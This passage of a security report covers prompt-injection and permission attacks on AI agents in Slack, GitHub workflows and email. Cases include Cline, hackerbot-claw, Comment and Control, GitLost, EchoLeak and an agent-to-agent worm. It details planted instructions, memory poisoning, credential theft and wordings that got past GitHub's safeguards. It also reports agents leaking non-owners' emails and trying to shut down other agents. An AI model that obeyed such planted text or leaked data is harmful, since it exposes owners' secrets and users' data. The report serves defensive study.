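A bundle attached directly to the channel still applies, however, and guests can use it through Claude. This makes it riskier to follow the advice to attach powerful credentials to private channels. If an administrator attaches a customer database directly to a private project channel, turns on Channel only and then invites a contractor, the contractor can query the database through Claude. A direct bundle also applies in a channel shared with another company, even if an administrator attached it long before anyone considered sharing the channel. An owner therefore needs to check which bundles are attached directly to a channel before inviting an outsider.

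Guests can also change what Claude remembers. Claude can read and edit a channel's notes for anyone it answers, and members use these notes to give it standing instructions. A guest could therefore leave a misleading note that affects the channel's work after the guest has gone. Claude cannot read or save workspace-wide notes while a guest is present, which confines the damage to that channel.

In July, Pluto Security listed channels with guests and channels shared with other companies among the places where Claude did not reply unprompted. By December, Claude could answer members' messages in those channels without being mentioned wherever "Channel only" applied, unless an administrator turned automatic replies off. Outside Claude's own threads, a guest's message that doesn't mention Claude reaches it only as context, but the guest can read whatever Claude then says to a member.

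On the Team plan, restricting Claude to the company's own Claude accounts does not always make people sign in to use it in a channel shared with another company. Anthropic tells Team customers to choose Restrict if they want Claude to stay silent in these channels. Claude does not reply there to bots or to the other company's Claude, but it still reads what bots post. A person who replies to a bot and mentions Claude can therefore bring the bot's text into a run.

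Direct messages can expose the access attached to the workspace. In July, Anthropic's documentation said that Claude did not support group direct messages. By December, Claude answered in them using the access bundles of the workspace and the organisation, and administrators could not set narrower access for one group. When Pluto Security sent Claude a one-to-one message in July, Claude refused to work until the user connected a personal account. By default, a member with no Claude account can now use Claude privately for a limited period, with the same access Claude would have in a new channel created by that member. An owner should therefore attach to the workspace only what every member may use.

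### What Pluto Security's injection tests found

Pluto Security ran its tests in July 2026 in a live workspace that it controlled. The researchers planted harmless marker text, used their own repositories and web addresses, and compared Claude's behaviour with Anthropic's documentation. In the injection tests, they hid instructions in material such as a support ticket, then asked Claude for an ordinary task, such as a summary.

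Claude refused the harmful instructions in Slack messages, GitHub issues and project documents, and usually pointed out the attempt. The researchers also tried to weaken its caution by stating in a channel instruction that any orders in pasted tickets were already approved. Claude followed the harmless part of that instruction and rejected the rest. In another test, a project's documentation contained a request for bug reports with details of the computing environment, which could have exposed sensitive settings. Claude filed the report but left those details out.

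Part of this resistance comes from the tool that fetches a Slack channel's history, which adds a warning that the text is untrusted and that Claude should treat it as data. The model still has to follow the warning, and earlier research found that such labels have little effect on how a model tells its sources apart. Pluto describes the resistance as model behaviour that can vary between attempts and warns that its selection of attacks was small. It does not report the number of attempts, so its results do not show how often a determined attacker would succeed.

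The boundary around private channels also held. When someone outside a private channel asked Claude from another channel to summarize it, Claude could not find it. A member who asked from outside the channel was also refused, even after giving Claude the channel's internal identifier. Claude read the channel normally when the request came from inside it, so an attacker would need to be able to invoke Claude there to get its messages this way. Protecting those messages therefore depends on careful control of invitations to the channel.

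### Shared memory

Anthropic explains that Claude keeps notes for each channel in addition to the shared workspace memory described earlier. A team can use the shared memory to tell everyone about a new procedure, but a false entry there can also reach people in other channels.

In a test by Pluto Security, one user saved a harmless made-up fact in a public channel. A second user, who had never belonged to that channel, asked about it in another one. Claude repeated the fact word for word and linked to the original message. Later, Claude brought up the same fact in answer to an open question that had not mentioned it, and disclosed that other people had recently asked about it. A fact saved in a private channel did not appear in a public one.

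Pluto's test note was harmless, but someone could save a false payment address or a wrong emergency contact in the same way. Such a note corrupts the facts that Claude works from, as the forged records did in the data injection attacks described earlier, and it contains no instruction for Claude to refuse. Claude's link to the original message lets readers check who wrote it, if they think to look.

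Claude was more careful about secrets. When a tester asked it to save an access code, it refused because other people could read the memory, and it agreed only after the tester said the value was not sensitive. It was less clear about who would see a note. When saving one, it told a user that the note would be available in future threads "in this channel", although people elsewhere in the workspace could also retrieve it. *What Claude Tag remembers*, Anthropic's documentation from the same month, said that memory from public channels was shared across the workspace.

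Removing Claude from a channel does not delete its notes, and they become available again if someone adds Claude back. So an owner who suspects someone has planted a false note needs to find and delete that note.

### Scheduled jobs

Claude Tag can run recurring tasks on a schedule, which Anthropic calls routines. In Pluto Security's test, one message from an ordinary channel member set up a daily routine. Claude didn't ask for confirmation, and nobody else had to approve the routine. Any channel member could then change or stop it.

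A scheduled job has the same access as a typed request, but it lets someone use that access for longer. A person who briefly controls a colleague's account could schedule a job that keeps reading from a database after the colleague changes the password. The job would post its results in the channel, where members could notice it, but they may overlook a daily summary in a busy channel.

According to Anthropic's documentation from June 2026, a routine also keeps running if its creator leaves the organisation, but stops if someone removes the creator from the channel. Owners who remove departing staff from the Claude organisation but not from the channel could therefore leave routines running that nobody is responsible for.

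Pluto tested whether planted text could make Claude create a job. It put a request for a daily routine into a support ticket and asked Claude to summarise the ticket. Claude summarised it, refused to create the routine and told the user to ask directly if they wanted one. Such refusals protect against outside authors only when the model recognises the attempt. They don't stop a channel member from openly asking for a harmful job. To prevent that, the owner needs an approval step in ordinary software.

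### What the logs record

If someone misuses the agent, the owner must be able to trace the action to a person. Claude Tag lets administrators download an hourly record of its network traffic. When Pluto Security asked Claude to contact a web address that no rule allowed, the proxy blocked the request, and the record showed the Slack user, channel and thread.

The same download leaves out Git, which developers use to store and share code, and traffic over the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools. Pluto had Claude create an issue on GitHub and found no record of it for that hour or the hours around it. A scheduled job that posted to Slack was also missing. The administrators' list of scheduled work showed the job's timing and prompt but not who had created it.

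Anthropic said in June that it records every routine, every memory change and every network call made with the agent's credentials, and that actions also appear in the connected services' own logs. Pluto's test does not disprove this, because Anthropic may hold records that the download omits. But an investigator who has only the download will miss code changes, which may be the most damaging thing the agent did. GitHub's log records the change under the Claude app's name, and the investigator then has to connect it to a Slack thread.

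Session transcripts can fill some of the gap. They contain everything Claude said and did, according to Anthropic's documentation from August. By December, Enterprise customers could read any that still existed through a separate API. An owner can set inactive sessions to be deleted after as little as 30 days, and Anthropic says the audit log does not record these deletions. Owners should choose a retention period longer than an investigation is likely to need.

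### A different kind of trigger in ChatGPT

OpenAI's workspace agents have a trigger that does not depend on channel membership. An outside program can start a published ChatGPT agent by sending it a message with an access token (*OpenAI's Trigger workspace agent runs*). OpenAI rejects the request if the token is invalid or lacks permission for that agent, so a stranger who can post in a channel cannot use this trigger unless they have a token or can influence a program that has one.

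The second possibility matters because the token identifies the program, not the person who wrote the message. In OpenAI's example, a company's software asks an agent to summarise a customer's complaint. The software is the invoker, but the customer may have written much of the text, so the owner should treat the customer as an author.

The program can also attach a label to a request so that later requests continue the same conversation. If a developer used one label for a whole chat channel, text from one member could affect the agent's answer to another. A separate label for each thread would limit this.

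The agent's answers also reach different readers than Claude Tag's do. OpenAI returns a link to a ChatGPT conversation, and the calling program cannot retrieve the answer through the same interface. People in a chat channel therefore see the answer only if the agent has another tool that posts there or someone copies it there. This reduces accidental disclosure, but colleagues are also less likely to notice when a run goes wrong.

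### Agents that take requests from strangers

Anthropic's rules are meant to keep outsiders from starting Claude. *Agents of Chaos*, the two-week study of OpenClaw agents on Discord and email, shows what can happen without such rules. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents carried out most harmless-looking requests from people who did not own them. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 listed files, ran commands and transferred data for a researcher who was not their owner and gave no clear reason.

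A researcher claimed to have an urgent problem and asked another agent, running on the open model Kimi K2.5, for a list of recent emails in a particular format. The agent returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the contents, the agent supplied the text of nine unrelated emails.

The wording of a request could matter more than what it would reveal. The team placed a made-up identity number, bank details and medical information in one agent's mailbox. The agent refused when a non-owner asked for the identity number alone, but when the person asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the sensitive data. A rule that tells a model to protect sensitive data may fail this way if the model does not recognize that an ordinary request includes such data. If the agent's software had been unable to open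 the owner's mailbox on a stranger's behalf, protecting the data would not have depended on the model recognizing it.

The impersonation described earlier also depended on the channel. When a researcher took the owner's display name in a channel where the agent was already suspicious, the agent compared the account identifiers and refused. In a new private channel, without that history, it accepted the name and obeyed. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Owners should block suspicious people in the platform's software, where the block applies in every channel.

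A non-owner could also keep control over time. One researcher persuaded an agent to help write rules for its Discord server and to save a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules, and later versions led the agent to try to shut down other agents and to remove people from the server. The agent also shared the link with another agent without being asked. The memory file contained only the link, so a review also has to check who can change the linked document.

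Some attacks used up resources instead of stealing data. At a non-owner's request, two agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In another test, ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each stopped an agent's mail server from working. Claude Tag lets owners cap spending for the organisation and for each channel, but not for one person's use in channels. A single member could therefore use up a channel's budget, after which Claude declines further work for everyone there.

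The agents in *Agents of Chaos* resisted many of the cruder attacks. One refused to spread hidden instructions to other agents, whether they came as encoded text, inside an image or as fake system commands. It also rejected more than 14 variations on false claims of authority. Pluto likewise found that Claude refused planted instructions. The requests that succeeded in *Agents of Chaos* mostly looked like normal requests for help, so an owner who tests an agent only with obvious injections may overestimate its safety.

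### Attacks that spread between agents

A channel with several agents adds the risk that one of them will pass an attack to another. A May 2026 paper by Zha and Wang examines this risk in group channels, where an agent may process messages from strangers and other agents, including messages not addressed to it.

Zha and Wang built what they call a worm, an attack that copies itself from agent to agent. The attacker posts one message in a shared channel and does nothing more. An agent saves part of the message in a file that it checks on a schedule. At the next check, the saved text leads the agent to post a new message, which another agent reads and saves.

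The attack worked in all three agent frameworks tested and reached three agents in a chain each time. It also spread unchanged between different frameworks in the same channel. Its speed depended mainly on how often the agents ran their scheduled checks. In one test, an infected agent that could only handle files and messages influenced another that could run commands, and the second agent used its broader permissions to do what the attacker wanted. In another test, an agent sent its own instructions and workspace files to an outside channel.

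The preprint reports that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in every attempt, but does not give the number of attempts. Both are older models, and newer ones may resist more often. The researchers ran the tests on their own accounts and do not name the frameworks they used, so others cannot yet repeat the tests. They also say that not every deployment would be vulnerable, since the result depends on the agent's permissions and on who can write in its channels.

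In tests of which permissions the worm needed, an infected agent without permission to send messages stayed infected but could not infect others. An agent without permission to write files could pass the attack on but did not stay infected. Removing both permissions stopped the worm, but also stopped the agent from doing its normal work. An owner with several agents can instead give the one with the most permissions its own channel, where the others cannot post. If the agents have to share a channel, the owner should assume that anyone who can write to the weakest agent can also reach the one with the most permissions.

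## Threats in public code repositories

A public code repository holds a software project's files and the record of changes to them. Anyone on the internet can read it, so it is open to far more people than a workplace chat channel. On GitHub, which hosts all the repositories discussed here, anyone with a free account can also post in it, and an agent working there may read those posts.

People outside a project mostly take part through issues and pull requests. An issue is a bug report or a request, with a title, a description and a thread of comments. A fork is a person's own copy of the repository, which they can change, and a pull request is a proposal for the project's maintainers to merge changes from a fork into the project. Unless the maintainers restrict it, any account can open an issue, comment, make a fork or open a pull request. Only people with write access can change the project's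 own code or merge a pull request. Maintainers can give helpers the triage role, which lets them label and assign issues but not change code.

GitHub can respond to these events automatically through GitHub Actions, which runs workflows. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists the steps to take when something happens, such as someone opening an issue, or at a scheduled time. Projects have long used workflows to test changes and publish releases. Many workflows now include an agent that sorts new issues, reviews pull requests or writes code. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026), a study of hidden text aimed at such agents, notes that the agents commonly hold a GitHub token and that any account can start many of them, for example by opening an issue.

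### How a stranger's event can expose a secret

Many workflows need credentials, for example to publish a new version of the software. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, the security researcher Adnan Khan calls these credentials the "crown jewels" for attackers. They include those stored by project members and a GitHub token that lasts for a single job.

When a pull request from a fork starts a workflow through the ordinary trigger, GitHub withholds the project's stored secrets by default. Another trigger, `pull_request_target`, gives the workflow the secrets and permissions of the project that receives the pull request. If that workflow then runs code from the fork, a stranger's code runs with the project's credentials. Workflows triggered by issues or comments can also use the project's secrets.

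When the workflow includes an agent, the stranger doesn't need to supply a program. The agent reads the issue, and if an injection succeeds, it may run commands on the machine that holds the secrets. It can also deliver the results to the attacker through a public repository's comments and workflow logs, which outsiders can read.

*GitInject* (2026) tested real agent workflows and found that one, which used OpenAI's Codex to review pull requests, could be made to reveal its GitHub token. An earlier step had saved the token in a file that the agent could read, and text in a pull request's description led the agent to reveal it. The paper's fix was to stop that step from saving the token. Attempts to steal a token through an issue's description failed in both a workflow running Claude and one running Gemini.

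Keeping secrets out of the agent's own step does not help if a later step uses the agent's answer without checking it. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) gives an example adapted from a workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository. The workflow puts an issue's title and description into the agent's prompt, then passes the labels the agent chooses to another step. An attacker might misdirect the agent, or use its answer to attack the script in that later step.

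Pull requests carry a further risk because they can change the agent's settings. *Claude Code Action* (2026), a June 2026 entry in the GitHub Advisory Database, describes a flaw in Anthropic's ready-made component for running Claude in workflows. The component loaded a configuration file from the pull request under review, and an attacker could use that file to run code and expose secrets without having to manipulate the model.

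### Why checking the invoker is not enough

Strangers can reach an agent directly or through a maintainer. On the direct path, the stranger's own action starts the agent, as when a workflow runs an agent on every new issue. On the trusted-maintainer path, the stranger writes something and waits for a maintainer to run an agent on it.

In 2025, BeyondMachines described an early case of the trusted-maintainer path, in which developers connect assistants to their own GitHub accounts. A planted issue does nothing until the developer asks the assistant to look through the open issues. The assistant then reads the planted text and, because it has the developer's access, can copy private code into a public pull request.

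Checking who started the agent blocks the direct path. *GitInject* recommends letting only a project's members and owners start the agent, so that outsiders can still open issues but cannot trigger a run. On the trusted-maintainer path, the check correctly passes because a maintainer did start the run, but the agent still reads the outsider's text, often with more permissions than an automatic run would have.

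Maintainers can miss attacks even if they read each issue before the agent does. GitHub's formatted view hides parts of the source text, such as HTML comments, that an agent may still receive. Visible instructions can look like part of a bug report, and people often use an agent to avoid reading every report closely. These limits are another reason, besides forged author names, to have software filter text by author before the agent reads it.

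### The Cline release

On 21 December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, added a workflow in which Claude analysed and responded to new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands. In *Clinejection*, Khan describes testing it in his own copy of the repository. In every attempt, instructions in an issue's title made Claude Opus 4.5 install software he had chosen.

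Claude's issue workflow had few direct permissions. Its GitHub token could read the code and edit issues, and the only secret it could access directly was an Anthropic API key. But it shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases. GitHub keeps this cache so that a repository's workflows can save time by reusing files. An attacker who could run commands in the issue workflow could plant altered files in the cache. When the nightly workflow loaded them, the attacker's code would run with access to the publishing credentials.

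Those credentials for publishing nightly test versions could also be used to release an update to Cline's main editor extension, because the extension's two marketplaces tie a publishing token to the publisher rather than to a single product. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, followed up three times without getting it fixed, and published it on 9 February. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, says the developers removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing their credentials. They then deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. The management page they checked showed no active tokens. Khan passed on an anonymous claim that the stolen credentials still worked, but Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

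On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised release of Cline's command-line tool. It installed OpenClaw on users' machines but contained no malicious code, according to Rizwan, and the source code and editor extensions were unaffected. Cline replaced the release after about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads from the security company StepSecurity.

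The unauthorised release was a real attack, but it is less certain how the attacker got the token. Khan found signs of tampering in nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February, before he published the flaw. He considered the issue workflow the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the attacker had used it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test in public before he had announced it, and then used the workflow.

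Cline removed its AI issue workflows, stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that verifies which workflow is publishing. Rizwan concludes that letting a model run commands while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The incident also shows that an owner cannot judge what a run can do from its token alone, because the most dangerous access came through the cache that the run shared with another workflow.

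### hackerbot-claw

Four days after the Cline release, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking workflows in other projects' live repositories. The account claimed in its profile to be an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. On 1 March, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, warned that the campaign was running code in public projects' workflows and stealing credentials.

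StepSecurity, which sells protection for repository workflows, identified seven targets. Its report, *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), gives conflicting totals for how many the attacker compromised. The successful attacks mostly used long-known workflow flaws and did not need an agent on the victim's side.

Trivy, a widely used security scanner, suffered the worst damage. One of its workflows used `pull_request_target` and ran code from the attacker's pull request. This gave the attacker a personal access token, a credential that carries an account's rights. The attacker used it to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious file to an extension marketplace. Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, removed the workflow, revoked the token used for the marketplace and restored public access to the repository.

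At Datadog, a monitoring company, the attacker got in through a workflow that any account could start by typing a command in a comment. The workflow inserted file names from a pull request into a shell script, and the attacker had hidden a shell command in a file name. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the attacker used the workflow's token, which could write to the repository, to add a branch with a harmless commit. Datadog's organisation-wide rules require a pull request to change a main branch and prevent workflows from approving pull requests, so the attacker could not alter the released code. The workflow held no critical secrets. Datadog fixed it the same day, and Sharma notes that the fix limited the comment command to members and owners.

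The attacker also tried prompt injection against two projects. In Datadog's main repository, the attacker opened two issues with instructions for a Claude-based triage agent to label every open issue or to change the file that lists who is responsible for the code. Claude recognised both attempts and continued sorting the issues. In the ambient-code project, the attacker opened two pull requests that replaced the file containing Claude's standing instructions. The workflow let any account start the agent and gave the agent a token that could change the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to follow the instructions both times and warned the maintainers, who later disabled the workflow.

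Sharma concludes that Claude's detection was the only defence that worked. But ambient-code had also limited Claude to a few commands for reading and commenting, which would have stopped it from making the requested change. Datadog's rules likewise limited the damage from an attack that had already succeeded, and its triage agent had no access to sensitive secrets.

Four refusals of fairly crude attacks are also weak evidence that more careful ones would fail. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may do better, but anyone with an account can keep trying by opening more issues.

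### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published "Comment and Control", a set of demonstration attacks that succeeded against three vendors' agents. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University assisted him, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Each agent could run commands on a machine that also held credentials, and each returned the stolen credentials through GitHub, so the attacker needed no outside server.

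The table summarises Guan's account, which ThreatCluster republished as *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

| Agent | Entry point | Who started the run | What leaked | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | The outsider | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one command, updated its documentation and paid $100 |
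| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | The outsider | A Gemini API key | Accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Hidden text in an issue | A maintainer, by assigning the issue to Copilot | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | Closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and paid $500 |

The attack on Anthropic's reviewer works only when the run has access to secrets, and by default GitHub withholds secrets from runs triggered by pull requests from forks. Anthropic said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan criticises Anthropic's fix because it blocked one command when others can reveal the same credentials. He recommends listing the few tools and secrets an agent needs and denying it everything else.

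GitHub protected Copilot more heavily. It removed credentials from the environment in which the agent's commands ran, scanned the agent's changes for secrets and restricted its network connections. Guan got past all three measures. The network restrictions could not stop the theft because Copilot has to send its work to GitHub, where the attacker could read it. GitHub called the exposure a known limitation of the design and said it was exploring further restrictions.

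The maintainer in the Copilot demonstration saw only a harmless request. GitHub's removal of hidden text should prevent attackers from concealing instructions this way, but a plausible but harmful request in the visible text would still reach the agent.

### The check that trusted every GitHub App

Anthropic's workflow component for Claude normally runs only for people with write access. In January 2026, the security researcher RyotaK found that the access check exempted every GitHub App, a kind of account that programs use. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains that the exemption seemed reasonable because a project's administrators usually choose which apps to install, so an app seems already approved.

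Anyone can create an app, and the app can open an issue in any public repository without being installed there. A stranger could therefore use an app to start Claude in a workflow that should have rejected them. Only one of the component's two modes also checked that the invoker was human.

By default, the component could read and change the project's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. RyotaK showed how an issue containing injected instructions could lead Claude to expose credentials that an attacker could exchange for this access. Anthropic ran the component in the repository that held the component's own code, so an attacker could have altered that code and reached every project that relied on it. RyotaK made a test commit as proof and did not report any attack on users through this flaw. Anthropic learned of the flaw on 12 January and fixed it four days later by rejecting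 apps in both modes by default. RyotaK published the details on 1 June.

RyotaK also found a mistake in Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues, which many projects had copied. The workflow let anyone start Claude, much as Cline's did, and gave the run a token that could edit issues. An attacker who stole this token could wait for a maintainer to open an issue that mentioned Claude, then change the issue's text before Claude read it. The permission check would still pass because the maintainer, a trusted person, had started the run. Attackers had exploited variants of these configuration mistakes in real projects before RyotaK's post.

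Anthropic responded by making Claude ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger, closing several routes for leaking data, and keeping credentials away from the commands Claude runs. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that the component could still expose a workflow's secrets when Claude processed untrusted text from GitHub.

In August, the security company CodeAnt AI described another flaw that let one person add text to a run that someone else had authorised. According to its *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, Claude could start when a maintainer labelled an issue, and a time limit was supposed to exclude comments added or edited afterwards. Sood explains in *Claude Code Action Bug* that the permission check and the time limit relied on different events, so someone with only the triage role could add text to a run that had the maintainer's authority.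 Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity.

An owner can close this kind of gap by tying each maintainer approval to an exact version of the text, so that the software asks for a new approval if anyone changes it.

### GitLost

GitHub Agentic Workflows let a team describe a workflow in ordinary language for an agent to carry out. In *GitLost*, a July 2026 post from the security company Noma, Levi showed how a public issue could make such an agent reveal private code. Noma demonstrated the attack on its own repositories.

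In the demonstration, assigning an issue started the agent's workflow. The agent read the issue's title and description, could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and could post a public comment. The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a sales executive's request after a customer meeting. When an automation assigned the issue, the agent copied a file from a private repository into a public comment.

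Assigning an issue normally requires at least the triage role, so an owner might assume that only trusted people could start this agent. The automation removed that protection by assigning an issue that any stranger could have written. GitHub also had safeguards against this kind of leak, but Levi got past them after trying several wordings.

It is unclear whether GitHub's author filter was active. According to GitHub's documentation, the filter keeps text by insufficiently trusted authors from reaching the agent and is on by default for public repositories. Levi's list of the workflow's settings does not mention it. The owner may have turned the filter off, or the issue may have come from an account whose text the filter allowed, since Noma controlled the organisation. The text might also have reached the agent by a route that the filter does not cover. The demonstration therefore does not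 show that a stranger could defeat the default settings.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to the agent's configuration. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that, according to the researchers, no code change can fix the flaw, and that GitHub had not documented it by early July. Owners can prevent this leak without waiting for GitHub by giving an agent that answers public issues access only to the public repository.

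### A penetration test of an issue-handling assistant

In 2025, researchers at IBM ran a penetration test on a company's unnamed coding assistant, attacking it with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They had access to the assistant's code and attacked a separate copy, so they did not put customers at risk. They published the results in May 2026 in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues).

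A developer started the assistant by adding a special tag to an issue. The assistant then received the whole issue, including comments, and a copy of the repository. One or more agents looked for the bug and suggested a fix, and a separate component chose the best answer. If the developer also requested a code change, other agents wrote it and offered it as a comment or pull request. The assistant used open models that its owner hosted.

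The threat model covered an outsider who could read the code and open issues, and an attacker with write access to the repository. The outsider had to rely on a trusted maintainer to add the tag, because only a developer could do so.

An outsider could corrupt the assistant's suggested fixes without changing the repository. When an issue's error report conflicted with the code, the assistant often relied on the report. A false report could therefore lead it to look for a nonexistent fault and propose a harmful fix. The assistant also explained in detail why injections had failed, and outsiders could practise in their own repositories before attacking someone else's.

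The researchers also used a planted issue to gain access to the machine that ran the assistant. The assistant could use only commands on an approved list, but some of those could run other programs. The researchers connected from the machine to an outside server and found copies of other repositories that used the service. An issue in one project could therefore expose another project's code.

The developers told Eykholt and colleagues that users who tagged an issue were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The researchers reject this because an issue can contain instructions that the person tagging it cannot see. They do not report how often their attacks succeeded, and the open models they tested are now old. The overly broad command list and the access to other projects' code would still be dangerous with a better model, because neither depends on how well the model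 resists injection.

### Which rights a run can safely hold

When a maintainer starts an agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported, the agent gets no more rights than the stranger would, because the stranger is the least trusted party in the run. The agent can propose a label, reply or code change, but separate software checks the proposal before it takes effect.

An agent that reads outsiders' text should not be able to edit workflow files. Khan found that Copilot could write new workflows and that GitHub required approval before Copilot's own actions could start them, but this rule did not stop other people from starting them.

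The API key used to pay for the model is also a secret, as RyotaK points out. Owners should keep it off the machine where the agent runs commands, or at least cap the spending on it. The limits in the table assume that they have done so.

| Event that starts the run | Who can cause it | Rights the run can safely hold |
|---|---|---|
| A new issue | Any account, including an app that a stranger created | Read the public repository and propose a label or reply |
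| A comment | Any account, unless maintainers have restricted comments | The same as for a new issue |
| A pull request from a fork, with the ordinary trigger | Any account | Read the code and run tests on an isolated machine without secrets |
| A pull request from a fork, with `pull_request_target` | Any account | The same as for a new issue, without running the fork's code or loading its settings |
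| A label or assignment | People with at least the triage role, or an automation that may respond to a stranger | The same as for a new issue, because a stranger may have written the text |
| A maintainer's request about a stranger's issue or pull request | People with write access | Read the public repository and propose a code change for someone to review, without access to secrets, private repositories or workflow files |
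| A schedule | People who can change the workflow, though strangers may write what it reads | The same as for a new issue if it reads issues or comments |
| A maintainer's request that involves no outsiders' text | People with write access | Change this repository within the limits of the task, with review before merging |
| A release | People whom the project allows to publish | Publishing credentials, in a workflow with no agent and no cache shared with less trusted runs |

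## Threats through email inboxes and web forms

Anyone who knows or guesses an email address can write to it, whereas posting in a public repository requires an account and posting in a workplace chat usually requires an invitation. If the owner has set an agent to process new mail, a stranger's message triggers the agent, so the stranger is both the invoker and an author.

An inbox agent often handles messages with nobody watching. Colleagues in a chat channel may notice a strange reply, but an inbox agent's reply may go only to the attacker. The mailbox also holds private correspondence and can send mail to any address, so an agent with full access to it meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta as soon as it opens a stranger's message. The owner can restore deleted files from a backup but, as UT Austin's slides point out, cannot undo a disclosure.

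Attackers can also keep trying with almost no effort. OpenClaw cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks on agents, in which 0.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, someone who sent 200 emails as good as the contest entries could expect about one success. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent also hid the harmful action from its user. Attacks through an unattended inbox can work without this concealment, so these rates may be too low for that setting.

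### Forms, tickets and calendar invitations

A contact form is even more open than an inbox, because the sender may not need a working email address. Many websites email each submission to a staff mailbox from the company's own form service. The email's sender is genuinely internal but a stranger wrote its contents, so a rule that accepts mail from inside the company would let it through.

Over time, a support ticket may collect a customer's complaint, quoted messages from other people, attachments and staff notes. Anyone copied into the conversation may be able to add to it. An agent that reads the whole ticket should have only the permissions of the ticket's least trusted author, even if an employee wrote the latest comment.

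A meeting's organiser writes the calendar invitation's title and description, and some calendar services add the invitation to the recipient's calendar before the recipient accepts it. An agent may read the text days later, when its user asks what is happening that afternoon. Unless the software keeps the organiser's address with the entry, the agent has no way to tell a stranger's text from the user's own notes.

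### What sender authentication proves

Email was not designed to verify senders, so a program can put any address in a message's "From" line. Mail servers now use three standards to check the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign.

With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether a message came from one of them. SPF checks the return address used during delivery, which can differ from the address in the "From" line. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against a key published by the signing domain. A valid signature shows that the signed parts of the message have not changed since that domain signed them.

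The third standard, DMARC, connects these checks to the address that people see. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. The domain's owner can also ask receiving servers to reject failing messages or put them in the spam folder.

A DMARC pass is good evidence that the visible domain authorised the message, but it is not evidence of the sender's intentions. An attacker can register a domain for about $10 a year (Litvak, 2026, *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*), publish valid records for it and pass all three checks. Mail from a free provider also passes, regardless of who opened the account, and so does mail from a stolen account.

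None of the checks covers the display name, which the sender can set to anything. Someone with a free account can use the name of a company's finance director, and a model that relies on the name may be fooled, as the agents on Discord were by an impostor. Ordinary software should compare the full address with the one on file. It should also take the authentication result from the owner's mail server, because an attacker can put a fake result in the message.

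Some legitimate mail fails authentication. Forwarding can break SPF, and a mailing list that edits a message can break its DKIM signature. The owner can treat messages that fail as coming from unknown senders and still let the agent answer general questions. If a message passes, the owner can link it to a customer's account, but its contents should not have any authority over the agent.

### EchoLeak

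The best-known early attack on an inbox assistant is EchoLeak, which exploits a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's mail, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

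An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the instructions. Its answer caused the employee's browser to send private data to the attacker's server. The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the mailbox, shared files or Teams conversations.

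The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee did have to use Copilot, but the threat model in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes that the victim does so at least occasionally during normal work.

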